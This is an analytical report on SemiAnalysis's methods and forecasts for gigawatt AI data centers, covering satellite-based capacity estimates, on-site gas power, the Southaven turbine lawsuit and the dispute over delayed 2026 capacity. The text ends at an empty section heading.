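# SemiAnalysis on gigawatt AI data centers: its model, its forecasts and its record

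## What is SemiAnalysis's data center model, and how does it estimate capacity?

SemiAnalysis is a research firm that studies the supply chain of artificial intelligence, from chips to the buildings and power plants that run them. Dylan Patel is its founder, chief executive and chief analyst. The firm has grown since 2020 from a solo venture into a team, according to *Dylan Patel*, a page on its website. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Patel says the firm has 90 people, many of them engineers or former hedge fund staff. Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros is the lead author on data centers, and Reyk Knuhtsen is another regular author. In an interview transcript on the site Versolexis, Patel names "Jeremy", evidently Eliahou Ontiveros, as one of the people who lead the data center, energy and industrials business.

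SemiAnalysis publishes a newsletter, and many of its articles are free for the first half and reserved for subscribers after that. It also sells equity research for financial investors, consulting, and a set of industry models. One of these, the Datacenter Industry Model, is the source of its judgments about gigawatt sites. Buyers get an Excel workbook, a dashboard, a year of quarterly updates and calls with the analysts. In November 2026 the product page, SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, listed coverage of more than 6,000 facilities and 200 companies, up from 5,000 facilities a few months earlier, with data from 2017 and forecasts to 2032.

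### What a gigawatt measures

Large data centers used to be measured by floor area, but analysts now use electrical power because area is a poor guide to capacity. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), an industry newsletter article, cites a 2010 ranking in which the largest building was a Chicago site of 1.1 million square feet. The Memphis warehouse where Elon Musk's company xAI began its Colossus 2 project has about the same floor area, and SemiAnalysis thinks it could hold more than a gigawatt of equipment.

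*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is enough power for around a million American homes. Epoch AI, which publishes its own estimates for large AI sites, describes power use at four levels: the AI chips, the servers, all the computing equipment, and the whole facility. IT power, which SemiAnalysis calls critical IT power, is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment. Facility power also includes cooling and other overhead, and at peak it is typically 1.2 to 1.4 times as large. A campus with 1 GW of facility power therefore has only about 710 to 830 MW of IT power, so a company that counts facility power can announce a gigawatt well before an analyst who counts IT power would. Epoch AI's hub tracked facility power when it launched in November 2025 and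 now ranks sites by IT power, so its older and newer figures need converting before anyone compares them.

The date a site comes online also depends on the definition. A building can have power and cooling months before its owner fills it with chips, and installed chips still need connecting and testing before use. Even then, capacity is an upper limit on power use, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that a facility does not necessarily run at full capacity at all times.

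### From a land purchase to a forecast

SemiAnalysis follows each facility through five stages, starting with land and permits. Land sales, zoning changes and county filings often come before any announcement. Permits can also contain engineering detail. Backup diesel generators pollute, so in the United States they normally need air permits, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the applications give the number and rating of the generators. Their combined rating often approximates the site's peak demand, though this rule is becoming less reliable at the largest AI sites, where some developers install much less backup.

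Once a site breaks ground, the firm's computer vision software flags grading, foundations and steel in frequent satellite images. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, an older description of the product, mentions a neural network for reading images that was then still in training.

The third stage, shell and fit-out, provides the first physical evidence of a data center's size. Satellite images do not show the chips themselves, but chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outside or on the roof, where an analyst can count it. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the small fans on air-cooled chillers are generally distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimetres per pixel, and that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors.

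In the fourth stage, the site gets electricity. SemiAnalysis looks for substations and transformers, reads utility filings and the queues of projects waiting for a grid connection, and obtains power data through Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests. In the last stage, the chips arrive and start running. Here the firm also uses its estimates of how many AI chips each company receives. It multiplies those shipments by the power each chip needs, including all associated equipment, and compares the result with the capacity of that company's buildings. If the chips need more power than the buildings can supply, either the company is short of data centers or one of the two estimates is wrong.

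The firm uses all this to assign each site its own timeline. It says it relies on permits, construction progress and satellite images rather than operators' promises, and writes a note for clients when its date differs from the operator's. The product page gives no formula for estimating a completion date from a half-built shell, or megawatts from a row of chillers. One published case makes it possible to infer the method for chillers.

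### The chillers at Colossus 2

xAI bought the Memphis warehouse on March 7, 2025. In September Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, reported that 119 air-cooled chillers stood on the site by August 22. They put the cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The implied ratios are simple:

- 200 MW ÷ 119 chillers = 1.68 MW per chiller
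- 200 MW ÷ 110,000 chips = 1.82 kilowatts (kW) per chip

The 110,000 "chips" must be graphics processors (GPUs), not GB200 modules, which contain two GPUs each. A standard rack holds 36 modules, or 72 GPUs, so under the second ratio it would draw 131 kW if 1.82 kW is the figure per GPU, but only 65 kW if it is the figure per module. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the actual draw at over 100 kW.

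A public filing provided a check the following year. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and then filed to sell shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes page 76 of the S-1 registration statement, which describes the first cluster at the site as about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power".

| Source | Chips | Power | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, from the chiller count | 110,000 | 200 MW of cooling | 1.82 kW |
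| SpaceX, as Epoch AI quotes it | 110,000 | 210 MW of "compute power" | 1.91 kW |
| Epoch AI's reading of SpaceX | 110,000 | 239 MW of IT power | 2.17 kW |

The size of the gap depends on what SpaceX means by compute power. Epoch AI takes it as the power of the servers alone and adds 14% for network switches and other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW and makes SemiAnalysis's estimate about 16% too low. If SpaceX meant all the computing equipment, the estimate was only 5% too low. An amended version of the filing, SpaceX's *S-1/A*, says that the two Colossus sites provide about 1.0 GW of compute power "with additional power capacity available for data center operations". That rules out facility power, but the glossary does not define the term, so either reading remains possible. xAI may also have added chillers between the August count and the start of the cluster; Epoch AI counted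 121 on September 8.

Either way, this is a good result for a method based on overhead images, and SemiAnalysis published it months before the owner disclosed anything comparable. It is weaker evidence for the model as a whole. Colossus 2 was an easy case because it had a single known owner and its rows of air-cooled chillers were in the open. The article also doesn't show how it got from 200 MW to 110,000 chips. SemiAnalysis tracks chip shipments, so it may already have known the size of the order. In that case, the exact match on chips would be better evidence that it has good contacts than that it reads images accurately.

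Most importantly, the estimate measured equipment already in place. A forecast has to assume how fast construction will go, and that varies widely. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, xAI did in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months, while SpaceX cites about two years as the industry benchmark for a new 100 MW site. Among the sites that Epoch AI tracked in late 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

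Even the start date of this first cluster is uncertain. A post by Musk showed some racks in place in July. In August the cooling was in place, but SemiAnalysis could see no substation or turbines beside the building, because xAI was generating the power across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI judged that the turbines there were not yet fully connected on September 8. On September 16, SemiAnalysis described seven of them as operating. Epoch AI dates the cluster from October 19. SpaceX says only that it brought the cluster online in 91 days. Ninety-one days from the purchase of the warehouse would be June 6, before the racks in Musk's post, so the company presumably counted from a later date. The site has since grown to an estimated 946 MW of IT power.

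### Epoch AI's public estimates

Epoch AI is the main outside check on SemiAnalysis because it publishes both its numbers and the way it gets them. Its analysts use much the same evidence: satellite images, permits, company statements and sometimes drone footage. Where they can see the cooling equipment, they calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The capacity per unit comes from a statistical fit to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, using features visible from above such as the number and diameter of the fans. The overhead term allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Where the analysts know the number of chips, they prefer a second formula, which they consider more trustworthy:

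IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The cooling method gave 210.5 MW for one building at a Google site in Omaha. This is close to the 212 MW or so calculated with standard conversions from the cooling-tower water flow stated in a permit. The method failed badly at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW. They recognised that this was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method also cannot handle Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious external fans.

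Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 1,000 MW, that means a range of about 714 to 1,400 MW. In November 2026 the three largest sites in its ranking were at 1,037, 946 and 824 MW, too close for their order to be reliable. The analysts also tuned the cooling model on some of the reference cases they use to describe its errors, so it may be less accurate on unfamiliar designs.

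Epoch AI's coverage is also partial. It includes planned sites only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, and it concentrates on those above roughly 100 MW. It estimates that its dataset covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. The dataset is not wholly independent of SemiAnalysis, because one of the figures behind Epoch AI's default ratio of facility power to IT power comes from a SemiAnalysis article. A misleading permit or photograph could also cause both organisations to make the same error.

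SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI do disagree in public. Around the start of 2026, SemiAnalysis released a video on the ten largest AI data centers, with Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus in the first two places. Data Center Richness observed that Epoch AI had Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, reaching a gigawatt first, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Much of the difference may come from how each defines a site. SemiAnalysis counts several linked campuses as one AI supercomputer, and it estimated that only about 500 MW of Google's gigawatt-plus in Columbus served AI. Until both use the same definition, the disagreement is little evidence of which one measures better.

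### What outsiders cannot check

SemiAnalysis sells its site-by-site forecasts, so outsiders cannot check how many forecasts in the 2024 or 2025 edition were right. The public sees only what the firm selects for its articles and videos, where it tends to mention its successes. The Colossus 2 article, for instance, says that the same data "called the Oracle deals many months ahead of the announcement". In August 2026 the product page, *Datacenter Industry Model*, advertised a quarterly score comparing the megawatts each large operator promised with those it delivered. By November the firm had replaced that passage with one about its own site timelines. The score covered the operators' performance, and neither version of the page includes a record of SemiAnalysis's own past forecasts.

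Another reason for care is that most of SemiAnalysis's clients have a financial stake in the build-out. They include hyperscalers (the largest cloud and platform companies), chipmakers, equipment vendors and many of the world's largest hedge funds. Their interests don't bias the estimates in a single direction, since a hyperscaler that buys the model to assess its rivals wants accuracy, and a hedge fund can profit from a delay as easily as from a boom. The free articles are more exposed to bias because they also advertise the paid product.

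SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Policies* sets out the firm's general approach to conflicts of interest. SemiAnalysis has hired an outside compliance firm, monitors employees' personal accounts, restricts trading in hundreds of semiconductor and AI securities, and issues no ratings or price targets. A second version, under the misspelt title SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices*, adds that staff need advance approval for every trade. A qualified supervisory analyst reviews research for institutional investors before publication. The policy expressly excludes the newsletter from that review, though most of the public claims about gigawatt sites appear there.

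The Information's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley* (2026) describes Patel as a hybrid of media, tech and investing. Patel pointed out that he published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's Rubin chips several days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised the firm's work on stage. That is some evidence of independence from Nvidia, but it does not address investing, where the firm's position may have changed since. Pipeline Road's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026) reports that a fund bearing the firm's name filed a notice with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on July 29, 2026, claiming exemptions that private investment funds commonly use. Such a notice does not list holdings, and the firm's compliance policy covers employees' personal trades but has no clause on a fund.

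## Why does SemiAnalysis expect AI data centers to generate their own power?

Most American data centers buy their electricity from a utility. SemiAnalysis expects that by 2028 most new capacity will instead run on gas turbines, engines and fuel cells on site. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power, because the generators are on the customer's side of the utility meter. Some of these sites will be off-grid, with no working grid connection. Others will use bridge power, running on their own generators until the utility connects them and often keeping the generators as backup afterward.

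SemiAnalysis argues that the grid has little spare capacity, that new supply takes years to add, and that AI computing earns so much that waiting for power would cost more than paying for expensive electricity.

### A crowded grid

*How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimated that US utilities and grid operators had received requests for roughly a terawatt (1,000 GW) of new load. Much of this is speculative. Developers who want one site often apply to several utilities. In mid-2024, the utility AEP Ohio had 35 GW of requests, 68% of them from applicants who did not control the land. Speculative requests still slow the serious ones, because every large load needs its own engineering study.

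A terawatt of requests therefore says little about how much anyone will build. The supply side is better evidence of a shortage. Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect the country to add only about 15 GW a year of firm capacity for all users, after discounting solar, wind and batteries for the hours when they cannot help. They expect new data centers alone to need more than that: 21 GW in 2026, rising to 84 GW in 2030. They define headroom as

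headroom = firm supply − peak demand − required reserves

and calculate that it turns negative by 2027. Public data point the same way. PJM, the largest US grid operator, bought enough capacity for 2027/28 to give it a reserve margin of 14.4%, against a target of 20%. New gas plants will not close the gap soon, since the wait for a turbine has grown from about 18 months to three or four years.

Headroom is measured in the hours of highest demand, so a data center that agreed to use less power in those hours could connect to a grid that is otherwise full. This would be cheaper than building a power plant. Ontiveros and colleagues accept that it could free tens of gigawatts, but they expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow adoption. If they are wrong, the case for private power plants is much weaker.

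### What six months are worth

Pandey and colleagues put the revenue of an AI cloud at $10–12 million per megawatt a year. For a 200 MW data center that opens six months early, this gives

200 MW × 0.5 years × $10–12 million = $1.0–1.2 billion

A contract between Microsoft and the cloud company Nebius supports the rate. Microsoft pays Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW, according to *Bypassing the Grid* by Michael Thomas, chief executive of Cleanview, which tracks data centers and power projects. That is $11.6 million per megawatt a year.

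The billion dollars is revenue, much of which must go toward chips and buildings, and some of it would be delayed rather than lost. Even so, at the prices Pandey and colleagues quote, nine 30 MW turbines, enough to supply a 200 MW load with spares, would cost only about $460–540 million.

Nine months later, the firm gave a far higher revenue estimate. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026) wrote in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that a gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year at gross margins above 90%, while a power plant for an off-grid gigawatt of IT power costs about $5 billion. On those figures, an AI developer could recover the cost of the plant in 20 days.

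Most of the tenfold jump arises because the two figures measure different things. The $10–12 billion per gigawatt is the rent that a cloud company charges for its chips. The $100 billion is what a developer such as Anthropic could earn by selling its models' output to software customers. The figures are compatible because a 90% margin on $100 billion leaves costs of $10 billion, about the rent for a gigawatt.

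But the sales figure rests on much stronger assumptions. All the capacity has to serve paying customers, with none set aside for training or free users, and prices have to hold as supply grows. At $100 billion per gigawatt, 40 GW of data centers would need $4 trillion of sales a year. SemiAnalysis's argument doesn't depend on this figure, because rent alone covers the $5 billion plant in five or six months. It does depend on the private plant arriving well before the grid connection would have.

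### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

The most efficient gas plants are combined-cycle plants, which use the hot exhaust of a large turbine to make steam for a second one. They are also the slowest to build, so data center developers mostly buy smaller machines. An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to drive a generator. Industrial turbines work in the same way, but their makers design them for use on the ground, with simpler parts and lower temperatures. Reciprocating engines have pistons, like a car's. Fuel cells make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction, without burning it. Pandey and colleagues gave these figures in December 2025:

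| Type | Cost per kW | Lead time | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial turbine | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | weeks for small units |
| Reciprocating engine | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | weeks if truck-mounted, up to 10 months for larger types |
| Fuel cell | $3,000–4,000 | – | weeks |
| Large combined-cycle plant | – | several years | about 2 years or more |

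The costs exclude fuel and maintenance, and they were already rising. The authors observe that the supplier with a free production slot tends to win the order, whatever its specifications. Holbrook and colleagues report that by September 2026 the first open slots for turbines were past 2030 and orders had moved sharply towards engines, which utilities seldom buy. Thomas found the same preference for small machines in his survey of permits, where only one project would use heavy-duty turbines onsite.

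### Spare capacity

The US grid delivers power about 99.93% of the time because thousands of generators back one another up. A private plant needs its own spare generators. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a 200 MW load, including cooling, served by 26 engines of 11 MW each. Their total capacity is 286 MW, 43% more than the load requires. Normally 23 engines share the load at about 80% of their capacity. If one fails, the other 22 increase their output to about 83% of capacity, and the remaining three can be serviced or kept in reserve. With 400 MW turbines, the same protection could require building a second power plant.

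In Shackelford County, Texas, the power company VoltaGrid is installing 2.3 GW of engines for a campus with 1.4 GW of IT power. SemiAnalysis calls this a 64% overbuild, but most of the extra capacity covers cooling and other overhead, which a grid-connected site in Texas would also have. At peak, this overhead raises the site's power need to 1.4 to 1.5 times its IT power. That leaves a margin of 10–17% for redundancy, much thinner than in the 26-engine example. Thomas counts 2.58 GW of engines at the site, which would raise the margin to 23–32%.

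Customers can also accept less reliability, which makes private power cheaper. A training run can resume from a saved copy after an interruption, and Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of the AI data centers Meta builds for itself aim for only 99% uptime and have no backup generators.

### Six obstacles

SemiAnalysis acknowledges that this is difficult, and Holbrook and colleagues describe six obstacles, starting with finance. A developer could once secure a grid connection for a few million dollars, but an off-grid plant needs billions early on. Lenders want a signed customer, customers want a credible opening date, and the developer cannot offer that date without paying deposits on equipment. Fermi America couldn't raise the money for its huge Texas project because it had no tenant. It describes the project as under construction, but Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build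 Their Own Power Plants* reports that satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months.

Air permits come next. Regulators look at a plant's potential to emit, meaning the pollution it would release if it ran flat out all year. For engines and simple turbines, 250 tons a year of any one pollutant triggers the full federal review, with air-quality modeling, strict pollution controls and public comment. The critical pollutant is usually nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help to form smog. Holbrook and colleagues take an illustrative rate of 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour for a plant with good controls:

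250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g = 219 metric tons, or 241 US tons

At that rate a plant reaches the threshold at about 259 MW, so almost any gigawatt campus exceeds it. The threshold is lower where the air already fails federal standards, as in Dallas and Houston, where it is 25 tons. A plant with the same emission rate would reach that at 26 MW. Some developers accept limits on running hours to stay below the threshold. Others choose fuel cells, which emit far less NOx. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico switched to them after its turbine plan ran into trouble.

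Even in gas-rich states, a pipeline near the site does not guarantee enough fuel. The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has a contract for enough gas to run about 750 MW of engines, but its pending air permit covers 5,230 MW. Generators are in short supply, and so are transformers and switchgear, which the data centers themselves also need. Labor is short too, and SemiAnalysis projects a gap of 288,000 workers in data center construction in 2027. Installing engines does not require boilermakers, of whom the United States has only 10,200, but it does require electricians, whom the data center also needs.

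The last obstacle is electrical stability. On a large grid, the spinning mass of many generators resists sudden changes in frequency. A private plant has far less spinning mass, and AI training causes sudden jumps in demand. At xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, the load swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts, so xAI added 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth it. But in a short circuit, batteries and fuel cells supply only 1.2 to 2 times their normal current, while engines and turbines supply five to ten times theirs, enough for a breaker to detect the fault and cut the power. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that no technology yet overcomes all six obstacles.

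### The turbines at Southaven

xAI got past the permit obstacle by crossing a state line. The computers of Colossus 2 are in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the border, and the turbines that power them are in Southaven, Mississippi. That took the air permit away from the Tennessee county that had permitted the turbines at Colossus 1. In July 2025 Mississippi's regulator told xAI that the new turbines needed no permit, because they were on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. Pandey and colleagues present this as a clever new way to choose a site.

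The civil rights organization NAACP (2026) sued in April, alleging that xAI had installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without an air permit. According to the plaintiffs' figures, reported by Stan (2026) in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, the turbines can generate at least 495 MW and could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year, nearly seven times the federal threshold of 250 tons. These figures imply an emission rate of about 0.36 grams per kilowatt-hour, more than three times SemiAnalysis's illustrative rate, so the turbines would reach the threshold at only about 73 MW.

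Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that residents have brought a separate class action over nearly constant noise. Meanwhile, the plant kept growing, and Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counted 59 temporary turbines, with about 1.3 GW of capacity, in satellite images from mid-May.

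Mississippi approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines in March 2026, and opponents appealed. The NAACP cites a study that puts the health damage from their particle pollution at $30–44 million a year. The permanent turbines are behind schedule. Mississippi Today reported that in July the state let 13 of the temporary turbines run beyond 12 months, three of them by up to five months, which makes it harder to defend them as temporary.

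On October 30 Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the lawsuit. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court. The Justice Department had also tried to end the case but failed on October 19. Judge Brown has not yet decided whether xAI must pay penalties or install pollution controls.

xAI could afford the penalties alone, which run to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, a year of penalties would total about $1.2 billion, roughly what Anthropic agreed to pay every month for computing at the two Colossus sites. An order to stop running the turbines would be far worse for xAI, which told the court that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The NAACP asked for such an order in May, as Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order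 Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reported.

Southaven is the best evidence for SemiAnalysis's argument that private power is fast, and it accounted for about two thirds of the behind-the-meter capacity that Thomas found in operation in mid-2026. But part of its speed came from an exemption that a federal judge has now rejected, so later developers should expect to wait for a permit.

### Orders, forecasts and doubters

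Ontiveros and colleagues forecast more than 40 GW of behind-the-meter data centers by 2028, and expect private power to supply well over half of the new US capacity that year. The numbers come from SemiAnalysis' *Energy Model*, a paid product that tracks individual generator orders. By September 2026 it listed 75 GW of binding orders for AI sites, including about 20 GW from the second quarter. Holbrook and colleagues expect about 3 GW of IT capacity to be running on private power by the end of 2026, so reaching 40 GW two years later would require about thirteenfold growth. Elsewhere in the same article, they describe the 3 GW as already running.

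The orders are large enough, since 75 GW of generators would support about 46 GW of IT power at Shackelford's ratio of engines to computers. But a binding order only commits the buyer to pay for a machine, not to build a plant. Holbrook and colleagues themselves describe speculators who order turbines without having a site, and failed projects that have begun to resell theirs.

For Cleanview's public count, Thomas found 59 projects in mid-2026 with about 90 GW of planned generation. Only 2.2% of that was operating and 1.2% was under construction. Another 36% had permits, and the rest was only announced or in early planning. The equipment he could trace adds up to about 27 GW, a little over a third of the 75 GW of orders that SemiAnalysis counts. Some of the difference may be orders missing from public documents, which SemiAnalysis's clients pay to see, but outsiders can't confirm most of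 the 75 GW.

Thomas expects 2.8 to 3.2 GW by the end of 2026, which looks the same as SemiAnalysis's forecast, but he counts generating capacity and SemiAnalysis counts IT power. At Shackelford's ratio, Thomas's range would support only about 1.7 to 1.9 GW of IT power. He expects between 5 and 13 GW of generation by the end of 2027, depending on delays. Even from 13 GW, reaching 40 GW by the end of 2028 would take extraordinary growth in a single year.

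At a Latitude Media conference, experts including the head of Joule, which is developing an off-grid campus in Utah, agreed that such projects would probably supply only a small fraction of new power. This doesn't quite contradict SemiAnalysis's forecast, because the forecast also counts sites that will connect to the grid later.

Holbrook and colleagues complain that unnamed critics have called private power a "science experiment" and "Dark Gigawatts". Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) attributes "Dark Gigawatts" to Christian Okoye, founder of the risk analysis firm Occam Edge. He is referring to the "dark fiber" of the dotcom bust, cable that companies laid but never used, and he says that power engineers doubt these sites will meet their reliability targets. The energy investor Jigar Shah calls the approach "flimsy" and predicts that much of the promised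 capacity will never appear. Tom's Hardware quotes the head of the energy company Eolian, who objects to old equipment "headed to the scrapyard" and to plants made of hundreds of small units.

Their doubts about reliability concern how often the machines are out of service. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that gas plants are typically down for maintenance for a third or more of the year. If that held for the 26 engines in SemiAnalysis's example, about 17 would be available on average, producing only 191 MW of the 200 MW required. Holbrook and colleagues assume 8,000 running hours a year in their maintenance example, or 91% of the time, which would leave a comfortable surplus. The newspaper's figure is for gas plants in general and may not apply to engines that run continuously, but few large off-grid sites have operated long enough to show whether it does.

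The early record is mixed. In July 2026 the turbines at an off-grid data center in Virginia went down for 24 hours, and it ran on diesel generators. Axios also cites reports that problems with power and cooling equipment took the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, offline for days at a time. Losing one day a year is worse than the US grid average but well within a 99% uptime target, which allows more than three and a half days. Ontiveros and colleagues admit that tenants accept such targets partly because "they have nowhere to go". If the grid catches up, tenants may be less willing to accept them.

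## Is half of the planned capacity late, as critics say?

In April 2026, news outlets began reporting that half of the data centers planned for that year in the United States would open late or never. SemiAnalysis replied in June that this was wrong and that its forecast for the year had barely changed. Independent counts support SemiAnalysis on how much construction is under way, but they don't yet show whether its forecast for the end of 2026 was right.

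### The original estimate

The figure came from Olivia Wang of the market research firm Sightline Climate. In *Data center outlook* (2026), Wang counted 777 projects above 50 MW that developers had announced since 2024, totaling 190 GW. About 140 of these projects, totaling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. A large data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, but in February only about 5 GW of this capacity was under construction, and 11 GW showed no visible progress. In 2025, 26% of the expected capacity was delayed, and another 10% of projects changed their dates without much notice. Wang concluded that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 could be late.

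The headlines applied this claim to the United States alone and added cancellations. TechSpot (2026), for example, described 30–50% of American AI data centers as "delayed or canceled". Sightline's figures were global, though Latitude Media (2026) reported that most of the 5 GW was in the United States. The figures were also for delays, and Sightline had found only nine outright cancellations.

Wang also expected a record year. Nearly 6 GW had opened in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and Wang told the outlet that 2026 was on track to beat it. The estimate implies as much:

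16 GW × (50% to 70% on time) = 8 to 11 GW

That is more than the 5 GW under construction in February. Either Wang expected several gigawatts to go from bare ground to operation in ten months, or the count of construction sites was too low.

Bloomberg's article of April 1 used American figures from Sightline: about 12 GW due in 2026 and, as SemiAnalysis cites them, about 5 GW under construction. KSST Radio's *Half of Planned U.S. Data Centers for 2026 Delayed or Canceled* (2026) put the share under construction at a third, which would be 4 GW. In July the claim seemed to gain a second source. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed*, attributed it to a firm called Currence, with the same 777 projects, 190 GW and 5 GW. But Currence is Sightline's new name, as its founders announced in Zou and Taylor's *The IPO boom is back, baby!*

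### SemiAnalysis's reply

SemiAnalysis published its rebuttal, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, on June 18. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that Sightline's list leans toward well-publicized projects by inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to be late. They say that two hyperscalers alone have more than 5 GW under construction in their own buildings, not counting what other developers are building for them.

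Sightline's list has large gaps. It leaves out smaller sites and anything announced before 2024. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), which uses site-by-site data from the firm Aterio, counts 8.5 GW of new capacity in the United States alone in 2025, well above Sightline's figure for the world. Goldman expects about 13.7 GW of new capacity in the United States in 2026, including 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter. Sightline's American list would total only 12 GW even if every project on it opened on time.

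The comparison with two hyperscalers is weaker because Sightline's 5 GW includes only projects due in 2026, while Knuhtsen and colleagues don't limit their figure to buildings opening that year. Property market counts show far more than 5 GW under construction, but much of it may be for 2027 or later. CBRE (2026) found 7.5 GW under construction in just eight North American markets in the first half of the year, and Data Centre Magazine (2026) gives 25.3 GW for the Americas.

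The two firms also mean different things by late. Sightline measures a project against its developer's promised schedule, while SemiAnalysis uses its own forecast, which puts most early-stage projects in 2028 or later whatever the developer says. If a newcomer promises 300 MW for 2026 and builds nothing, Sightline records a delay but SemiAnalysis has no reason to change its forecast, so they can both be right. Goldman's analysis combines the two views. Historically, only 72% of data centers due within a year have opened on time, and Goldman expects that share to fall to about 60%, but it still forecasts a record year.

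### Why a stable forecast may still be wrong

SemiAnalysis's main evidence for its own accuracy is that its forecasts for North America at the end of 2026 hardly changed in six months. The forecast changed by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build for themselves, and by less than 5% for colocation, where they lease from a developer.

The unchanged forecast shows consistency, but a forecast can stay the same because it was right or because the evidence against it is not yet available. The total can also stay the same when delays at some sites cancel out additions at others.

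The percentages may also understate the changes if the forecasts cover all capacity standing at the end of the year, because most of that capacity already existed when the year began. Goldman's figures imply a US total of about 59 GW at the end of 2026. A 5% change in that total would be 2.9 GW, more than a fifth of the capacity Goldman expects to open during the year. A 1% change would be about 0.6 GW, or 4% of the capacity expected to open.

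Knuhtsen and colleagues also say that they "successfully predicted" 1.7 GW of active power at the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2026. They wrote this in June, with half the year left, so their forecast had only matched the company's own guidance, which CoreWeave could still miss.

SynMax, another firm that works from satellite images, is more pessimistic. It estimates that 40% of AI construction sites may be more than three months late, according to AllMind's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies building them deny it. SemiAnalysis cannot dismiss this estimate as a count of projects that exist only in press releases, because these sites are already under construction. However, a three-month delay changes the total capacity opened in a year only if it pushes the opening past December 31.

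### Three kinds of delay

Knuhtsen and colleagues sort late projects into three groups. Many were never realistic. Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus with its first 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. In June 2025, APR Energy said the first phase of a 400 MW Texas campus would come in early 2026, though it was still looking for a customer. CloudBurst, also in Texas, is a more serious project. It broke ground in November 2025 and promised 50 MW for 2026, but some public lists show the entire planned 1.2 GW campus as due that year.

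Other projects are real but have overly optimistic schedules, often because the developer is inexperienced. The last group is well-funded projects that run into permit trouble or local opposition. SemiAnalysis cites Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which it now expects to get power in 2029.

To tell serious projects from speculative ones, SemiAnalysis looks for at least two of the following, and preferably all three:

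- **Land:** a purchase, a long lease or an exclusive agreement.
- **Power:** a grid connection or an order for onsite generators.
- **Permits:** approval to build and, where the site will generate its own power, an air permit.

It also looks for orders of equipment that takes a long time to arrive, since these require deposits.

Such a filter removes most of the data center demand in Texas. In April 2026 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW from large users, nearly five times the state's record peak demand of about 85 GW. Data centers accounted for over 87% of this, or about 357 GW. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of it phantom demand, which leaves about 46 GW, still more than half of the record peak. Speculative requests slowed after a state law, Senate Bill 6, began to require proof of control over the site and a study fee of at least $100,000.

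The test is useful for deciding whether to include a project in a forecast, but less useful for predicting when it will finish, because a developer can have land, power and permits and still finish six months late.

### Nebius in New Jersey

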